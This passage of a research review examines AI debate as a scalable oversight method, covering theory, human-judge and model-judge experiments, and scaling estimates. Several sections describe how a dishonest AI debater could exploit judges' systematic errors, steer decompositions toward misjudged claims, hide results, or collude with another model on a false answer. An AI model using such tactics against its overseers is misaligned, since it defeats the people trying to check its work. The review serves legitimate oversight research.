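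An AI system that chooses which experiments to run, or which parts of a program to test, is in much the same position as the prosecutor. But Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor reports every result honestly and that the judge knows how the investigation works. An AI system may hide both its results and the reasons for its choices, so a real judge could do worse than the one in their example. In a debate, the opponent therefore needs access to the same tools, not just the chance to comment on evidence the first debater produced.

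In all three models, the judge correctly understands any fact a persuader proves. Even the naive judge in Milgrom and Roberts is naive only about the facts that persuaders leave out.

### Errors a debater can look for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies mistakes that people make in a consistent direction. *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the ways people could introduce these systematic errors into training. Such errors are worse than the misunderstood steps in the earlier example because a trained debater can look for them.

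In 2025 the institute's researchers proposed a form of debate that tolerates some human errors, even if no one knows where they are. They assume that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1%. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark up to 1% of all possible questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any other. Alice therefore needs an argument that would survive even if the most damaging 1% of human answers were wrong. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

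A full list of marked questions would be far too long to write down, so the researchers use a method similar to cross-examination. A frozen copy of Bob says whether a given question is marked, and it starts afresh each time so that its answers stay consistent. Sampling questions at random shows whether the copy marks too many. But the copy would need to do a great deal of thinking in advance, and the researchers weren't sure how to avoid this.

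One reader objected that Bob's allowance may be far too large. A claim about one hotel might depend on a hundred questions, a negligible share of all the questions people could answer. Bob could mark all hundred, and Alice would lose even if people answered every one correctly. The reader also asked how anyone could measure the human error rate on questions with no answer key. The reply suggested using better-resourced teams of experts for comparison, or raising the allowance until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. The second method would keep the system useful but wouldn't guarantee that the allowance is safe, and the reply admitted that this "isn't amazing".

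The 1% error rate also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer them towards strange questions that they would never otherwise meet, and people could be wrong about all of those. Researchers can describe these questions by recording which ones debaters raise, but they still have to assume that people are nearly always right about them.

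The danger is easiest to see in recursive debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as debaters breaking a complex problem into simpler subproblems. Suppose this produces 1,000 small claims, and people reliably misjudge ten of them. A debater who controls the path through the argument needs to reach only one of those ten. If the protocol instead picks a claim at random, the chance that the judge gets it wrong is only 1%. But random choice doesn't help much if the debater writes the decomposition, because the debater can fill it with the kinds of claims people get wrong.

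In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to this kind of attack. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues more broadly treat the supervisor as part of the alignment problem. They point out that AI systems can solve expert-level problems but fail in ways people don't expect. If so, a judge who learned to gauge competence by dealing with other people may misjudge an AI's.

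### Yudkowsky and Irving

Disagreement about how far a skilled debater could exploit such errors is part of a larger one about whether people can supervise much more capable systems at all. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, debated Irving for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on AI alignment. Irving, formerly at AISI, was by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. The forum user gustaf (2026) published a record of the debate in *Transcript*.

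Yudkowsky and Irving began by stating beliefs they expected each other to reject, and raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving signaled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

Human judges may have a more serious weakness than ordinary bias. People evolved to resist persuasion by other people, so their defences may be only strong enough to resist human persuaders. An AI system that searches vastly more arguments might find one that no human would have thought of. Some computers have a flaw that lets an attacker take control with a single malicious message, and a helpful message sent afterwards can't undo the damage. If human judgement has a similar flaw, an honest debater's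 reply would come too late, however good it was.

Self-play gives debaters equal skill, but that doesn't protect against an attack that leaves the judge unable to weigh the honest debater's reply. Equal skill may well be enough against ordinary deception, because an opponent can point out a misleading statistic or an omitted review, and the judge can then change their mind. The disagreement over whether more argument leads to truth is therefore partly about how many of a judge's errors can be corrected.

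In written comments, Irving sets conditions for debate, such as stability, that concern the argument and the debater. An argument could meet all of them and still end in a claim that people consistently misjudge. Kenton and colleagues find that adding an opponent reduces judge hacking during training, at least when the judges are models.

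## Experiments in which people judge debates

In 2022, two experiments in which people read arguments for opposing answers found no benefit. Later experiments found that people judge better with two opposing debaters than with one advocate, though the gain varies a lot with what the judges can see and what they already believe.

### Arguments that did not help readers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers produced 2,944 short arguments, half for the correct answer and half for a tempting wrong one, each with a few quotations from the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for.

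The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could look at the story during that time. In one condition they had only the story, in another the story and the quotations, and in a third the story, the quotations and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

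The two arguments never responded to each other, as they would in a debate, and Parrish and colleagues suggested that counterarguments might help judges. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges did about equally well with and without arguments.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

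In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues used questions from the same set but hid the story from the judge, except for verified passages that debaters quoted. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

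| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person, for an assigned answer | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One copy of GPT-4, for an assigned answer | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good). With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June.

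Human consultants showed judges 5.8% of the story on average, while debaters showed them 3.5%, yet judges did worse with consultants. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get key evidence from them that an opponent would have volunteered.

GPT-4's consultancy score was as high as it was partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

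Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that people judged more accurately with AI debate than with consultancy. They hid the stories from the judges and marked genuine quotations. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with the whole transcript limited to 900 words. For each statement the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The difference was significant both when judges could put questions to the debaters (p = 0.048) and when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001). On a separate set of questions, people with no help were right 60% of the time.

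The gain from 60% to 88% doesn't isolate the effect of argument, because the unaided judges saw none of the story. Parrish and colleagues had already found that quotations help by themselves. When Khan and colleagues tested model judges, quotations alone produced higher accuracy than quotations with arguments, and arguments alone did worst. They didn't run that comparison with people, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations. Much of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding the right evidence. The opponent still matters, since consultants in the earlier study, who had no opponent, quoted more and left their judges less well informed.

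### More skilled debaters

Debate depends on judges becoming more accurate, or at least no less accurate, as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues tested this by building 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it persuaded a model judge. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this truth advantage (how much easier it is to argue for true claims than false ones when both sides are equally skilled) was larger for better debaters. When equally skilled debaters met, the judge's accuracy rose with their rating. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants improved, because they improved most at defending wrong answers.

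In a smaller test with people, judges were also less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, both weaker than GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was about the same with either of the weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated the two 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. This suggests that model judges are an imperfect guide to what persuades people.

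This is the most direct evidence from these studies that more skilled debaters help judges reach the truth, but it covers a narrow range of skill. The stronger debaters were stronger partly because they used more genuine quotations and invented fewer. The models' training had also encouraged honesty. Early on, they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, so Khan and colleagues rewrote the instructions and chose the most plausible wrong answers. A debater that improves from conceding to arguing competently may behave differently from one that improves further by learning to deceive. But the honest side had room to improve too, since in two thirds of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

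### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views, unlike the plot of an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges gave a verdict before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

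| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). Most of that gap comes from the mainstream judges, whom consultants often talked out of correct answers. Among sceptical judges, the gap of about five points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

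The consultancy sessions suggest that even without an opponent, consultants are more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. When a consultant argued against the judge's first answer, a correct consultant changed the judge's mind 75% of the time and an incorrect one 51% of the time. Accuracy still fell slightly overall because judges had usually started out right, so incorrect consultants argued against 140 correct first answers, while correct consultants argued against only 83 wrong ones.

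Debate did less to help judges know how much to trust their own answers. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

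### Unfamiliar science, with 507 judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study on subjects most people know little about, such as mirror life and controlled nuclear fusion. The study appears in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after checks for attention and speed. Each person judged only one transcript, so nothing they learned from one session could affect their judgment in another.

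Each participant first said which of two general statements was true, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The participant then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded early research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the specific statements, in three rounds of at most 100 words per turn, and the participant chose again. The debaters' advantage was that they knew more than the participant, as there was no hidden text and no tool to verify quotations.

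| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | 58 to 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 | 53 to 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 | 57 to 73 |

The p-values allow for the large number of tests. Debate produced a significant gain and consultancy did not, although consultancy raised confidence by more.

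Which judges switched answers is better evidence for debate than the overall accuracy figures. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have improved even if people had simply guessed again. But they would then have switched from right answers at the same rate as from wrong ones. Instead, 19 of the 54 who began with the wrong answer switched, compared with only 4 of the 38 who began with the right one. In consultancy, the two rates were almost the same, with 16 of 39 switching from the wrong answer and 18 of 41 from the right one.

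Final accuracy in the debate group was only 57.6% among 92 people, too close to 50% to rule out guessing. The group's nine-point lead over consultancy would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and roughly half of the difference in improvement comes from its lower starting accuracy. Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

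In the second condition, people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about another point in the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues take that accuracy as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show that they are equally good.

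Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues studied people who had read a debate on the question, some of whom later discussed it with others. Overall, 61% were right, compared with 75% of the most confident 28%. Khan and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in debates about stories hidden from the judges. Dropping verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts and raised accuracy to 94%. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, as long as debaters haven't learned how to make judges confidently wrong.

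### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also combined judges after the fact into 72 groups of three, whose members had read the same debate but did not meet. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). When votes were weighted by the voters' confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028), the latter being the highest final accuracy for people in the study. Weighting gave the right answer in two more groups out of 72, a difference that may well be due to chance.

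The size of the gain from voting is unsurprising. If individual judges are right 60% of the time and err independently, the jury theorem predicts that a majority vote of three will be right about 65% of the time. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% by pooling up to six verdicts per question. Voting increases the advantage judges get from a debate, so it is useful only if the debate has given them one.

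Discussing a debate with others did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In another condition, groups of two to four people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, a gain that was not significant after correction (p = 0.118). After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, while average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. When people instead discussed the debate with two language models, their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

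### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of significance (p = 0.068), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve.

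To leave more room for improvement, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the general subject. Debate then helped GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%, p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%, p < 0.001), but not GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's title is a little too strong, since three of the models gained significantly in at least one set-up. The instructions also told models to stay in character and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that didn't change its mind may have been following the instruction to stay in character.

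Some of the model judges' failures had little to do with the content of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges. GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy when it played the part of their human participants, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two received one belief and the third received the opposite. They read the debate, answered, and then discussed it. A lone judge with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this pattern could count against debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

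That would be an important result, but the evidence for it is thin. After correction for multiple tests, the difference in panels of three was not significant (p = 0.55, or 0.22 after also allowing for how confident the judges were). The judges may have held the false belief more firmly. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, correct judges who were alone or outnumbered gave in 11.1% of the time, and incorrect ones 27.8%. This change between uniform and mixed panels was significant (p < 0.001).

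Requiring uniform panels of three to reach a consensus did clearer harm, lowering accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), though part of the drop arose because panels that never agreed were counted as wrong. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Enlarging panels from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

### More rounds, more words

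Most attempts to add more argument to a debate left accuracy where it was.

| What researchers added | Who judged | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A round of counterarguments (Parrish and colleagues) | People | None |
| Up to six rounds (Khan and colleagues) | Models | None for GPT-4-Turbo; a fall after two rounds for GPT-3.5 |
| Questions from the judge (Khan and colleagues) | People | None |
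| Statements of 300–350 words, against 80–110 (Khan and colleagues) | People | Small at most: 86% to 92% across all tests with GPT-4 debaters |
| Discussion after the debate (Carro and colleagues) | People | None, while confidence rose |

Over half of the human judges whom Khan and colleagues surveyed found longer arguments easier to judge, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. Model judges tended to prefer the longer argument even when it was worse. Neither preference is evidence that longer arguments make verdicts more accurate.

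Other evidence suggests that more argument could help judges. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing their mind. They recommend making judges wait for one more round. That seems sensible, but to tell whether stopping early caused the errors, one would also need to know how often judges stopped after one round and were right. The researchers who hid the text never assigned people to debates with different numbers of rounds.

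Consultancy did improve with more rounds when models judged, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. In debate, the opponent already has that effect. These results fit the 2018 proposal, which called for short debates, and count against the broader idea that more argument of any kind brings judges closer to the truth.

### Assigned sides and known answers

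In all these studies the researchers chose who would defend the wrong answer, which makes it easy for debate to outperform consultancy. Zhang and colleagues point out that everyday use of AI resembles consultancy, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But an ordinary assistant is usually right more often than chance, so debate's advantage over consultancy in these studies probably overstates what debate would add in practice.

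The dishonest debaters were also weaker than those the proposal has to withstand. Selecting the best of 16 drafts is mild pressure compared with training a model on thousands of verdicts. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the study measures how judges do on average, not how they do against an opponent who picks the claims they are most likely to get wrong. Their rules may have made lying even harder, because each debater had to argue in line with the general statement behind its position to keep the two sides distinct. The debater defending the false account of American aviation policy therefore had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent could cite Concorde in reply.

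Similarly, Michael and colleagues worry that their human debaters may not have found the best dishonest strategies or may have given up too early. None of the debates was long enough for an obfuscated argument with hundreds of steps.

Each question had two possible answers, one of them true, and the researchers working with stories chose questions whose answers careful readers agreed on. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements without having experts verify them. They describe the task as structurally simple because it requires unfamiliar facts but no long chain of reasoning. A proposed research plan, by contrast, has no answer key and may be partly right. Khan and colleagues add that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who can't read the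 original couldn't tell.

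## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

With a model as judge, researchers can run thousands of debates and can let the judge see everything the debaters see. They can then separate two ways debaters might help: supplying information the judge lacks, such as a passage from a hidden story, and helping with reasoning the judge can't do alone. The debaters in these experiments weren't trained to win.

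### Four or six pixels of a hidden digit

Irving and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2018, when language models could not yet argue well. The judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit it couldn't see. Two debaters who could see the digit took turns revealing bright pixels, four or six in all. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones.

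The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could test them on the judge itself, so the liar was a strong opponent for this particular judge.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar need not commit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar who didn't have to commit won if the judge picked any wrong digit, and so could leave several wrong digits possible until the end. When the liar had to name one false digit in advance, the honest debater had the easier job of finding pixels that ruled out that digit. This fits the 2018 argument that a debate can be short if each side has to stick to its answer. The judge's 88.9% also reflects a strict test, because an image counted as a success only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies.

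When the dishonest debater still won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This is probably because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't show, for example, the gap at the top that distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

The experiment tests only the supply of information to the judge. It shows that honest selection of evidence can beat dishonest selection when nobody can forge evidence. It doesn't show that an opponent was needed, since an honest helper choosing every pixel would presumably have done even better.

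### Hidden articles and visible problems

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared tasks with and without information asymmetry, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds.

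The table compares the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone, leaving out the questions about images.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

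Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but assigned consultancy is easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues found neither of the two results they had said would be strong evidence for debate. Judges who read the article did better than judges who heard a debate about it, and on problems the judges could see in full, debate gave a small advantage or none.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant judges of visible problems for oversight, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. One result of p = 0.037 among so many comparisons is weak evidence. The visible problems matter more than the hidden articles because supervisors of advanced AI will probably fall short in reasoning as well as information. Carro and colleagues take up this point from the study, and their own model judges gave mixed results.

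Kenton and colleagues then read 24 debates on visible problems in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were artificial logic puzzles built from premises such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of those, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the dishonest debater's case. The other 12 concerned common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the wrong answer.

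The logic puzzles are a clear case of reasoning the judge couldn't do. It had all the premises and often a correct refutation, but still got the last step wrong. The proofs assume that judges don't make such errors. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict tended to lower accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then follow their own reasoning over better reasoning from the debaters.

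In debates consisting only of opening arguments, the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on tasks with a hidden article, but changed little on tasks without one. Honest debaters had an advantage at every skill level, but unlike in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the advantage didn't clearly grow with skill.

### When the model chooses its answer

An AI system in ordinary use argues for the answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by selecting the sessions in which a debater or consultant had been given the answer it would have chosen. On the visible text problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would therefore be 84% accurate while providing no oversight.

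How the judge does when the stronger model is wrong matters more for training. In open consultancy, judges accepted wrong choices about as readily as right ones. In open debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected more right ones. On tasks with a hidden article, these two effects together made judges less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while failing to reward a right one mostly slows learning. That favours debate, unless the judge rejects so many right answers that the model learns little.

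### How success depends on the gap in strength

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often oversight succeeds from the abilities of the two sides. They gave every model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, the chance of a correct verdict is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

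A judge with the same rating as the debaters is right 50% of the time, compared with 64% for a judge rated 100 points higher and 36% for one rated 100 points lower.

They then related these ratings to general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat below some level of general ability g₁, rises in a straight line between g₁ and a higher level g₂, and stays flat above that. Between the two levels,

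skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where g is general ability, E₁ is the skill of the weakest models and α is the number of points of skill gained per point of general ability.

They tested this on three-round debates, with 20 questions from each of four sets. On three of the sets, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed about level. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising because stronger debaters didn't fool judges more often. But defenders of debate who claim that judges become more accurate as both debaters improve need a stronger result. The level ratings count against that claim, though only moderately, because the models covered a limited range of ability.

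They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the strongest system is 400 points above the first supervisor. They allowed intermediate steps, in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next supervisor. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply.

With the best number of steps, the estimate for debate was 51.7%. The estimates for three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden faults in code, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. This comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's estimated success is less than two percentage points above guessing, and it approaches 50% as the gap widens. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the general ratings of the models in the study spanned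 only 274 points.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker judge that can see the problem. One model, the proposer, wrote a program for a coding contest or solved a visual puzzle, then defended its answer. A critic (another copy of the same model) said whether it agreed and why. The judge, which also saw the answer, decided whether it was right. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic.

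Judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41. The table's last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own, such as tracing the program on an example.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
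|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 (p = 0.23) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 (p = 0.93) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at it. Most of the benefit came from judges no longer approving wrong answers.

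One contest problem asked for a tree with n nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the examples in the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a new case with three nodes, where the smallest total is 5, and found the fault.

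The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The program printed 4 when n was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic identified this case, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a special rule for n = 0 that the program didn't have.

This condition matters for the convergence assumption because debate raised the judge only to about the critic's level. In the three successful pairings, the judge ended within about three points of the critic's own score. Argument moved the judge towards the critic's answers, which were closer to the truth only because the critic was the better classifier. When the critic is no better at the task than the judge, more argument from it is no reason to expect a better verdict.

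It also complicates the principle that checking is easier than doing. In every pairing, including the two where debate failed, the stronger model was better at assessing answers than at producing them. The pairings where debate failed differed from the others in the gap between the two models' ability to assess answers.

Elasky and colleagues tested this further by replacing the judge in the Qwen3.5-122B pairing with the 122B model itself. The debate score rose only from 0.833 to 0.837, while the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, so debate's advantage shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. The original prompt had also inflated the advantage by making the smaller judge discount one-sided arguments too heavily. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage with the smaller judge was 0.073.

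The condition is encouraging for real oversight, because critics much stronger than their judges should be easy to find as AI improves. But a wider gap may also make the critic's objections harder for the judge to check, and in the two failed pairings judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairings can't show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more, especially since the pairings where the critic had no advantage were also the ones where the judge checked less. A language model also scored the judges' behaviour, with no human check. The critics were free to agree with the proposer, so they are a poor guide to how a critic would behave if it were willing to mislead the judge to win.

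Developers could measure the critic's advantage before relying on debate, but only on questions with a reliable answer key. Even coding tests can be unreliable. In an earlier experiment by the same group, judges approved 90% of programs labelled wrong after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers blamed faulty tests and found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task specified a series that included both its start and end dates, which gives ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine.

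### Resolving a disagreement

If much of the benefit comes from a well-informed critic, the two stronger models might do better to collaborate than to compete. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using pairs of models that had given different answers, one of which was always right, to very hard multiple-choice questions.

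In each turn, each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which is the premise, inference or smaller question on which the disagreement depends. If two advisers disagreed about Bali, for example, the crux might be whether an expedited passport would arrive before the flight, which the traveller could look up. Each model then reconsiders and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

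The figures are averages over 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets.

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge, after a five-round debate | 49.2% |
| Judge, after two separate one-sided cases | 57.0% |
| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two stronger models, alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average. The advantage was 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 for GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4. Debate did no better than choosing at random between the two proposed answers, so the fact that the debaters had narrowed the options to two is enough to explain its large lead over the unaided judge.

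The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little to the 62.1% accuracy. The stronger models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore seldom had an unresolved crux to check, and the accuracy mostly measures how well two strong models settle their differences.

Models seem to settle their disagreements somewhat better than chance. When Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each model started out right about half the time, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. But the models differed greatly in how they responded to arguments. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer about 87% of the time when its own was wrong, and 86% of the time when its own was right. Kimi K2 Thinking changed 48% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. Discussion can bring a pair of models closer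 to the truth only if at least one of them can tell a good argument from a bad one.

With stronger judges, debate led by about three points. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the stronger models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a dishonest model could defeat the method. This is a serious limit for oversight, because two models that share an error or a reason to deceive can agree on a false answer, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will approve it.

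### One round or several

Three of these studies allow some comparison between shorter and longer exchanges.

| Experiment | Shorter exchange | Longer exchange | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden digit, liar commits | Two pixels each | Three pixels each | 85.2% to 88.9% |
| Hidden digit, liar need not commit | Two pixels each | Three pixels each | 59.7% to 74.4% |
| Nine question sets | One round | Three rounds | No significant change |
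| Code and puzzles | The critic's opening only | Two further rounds of speeches | No significant change; 94–99% of verdicts identical where debate helped |

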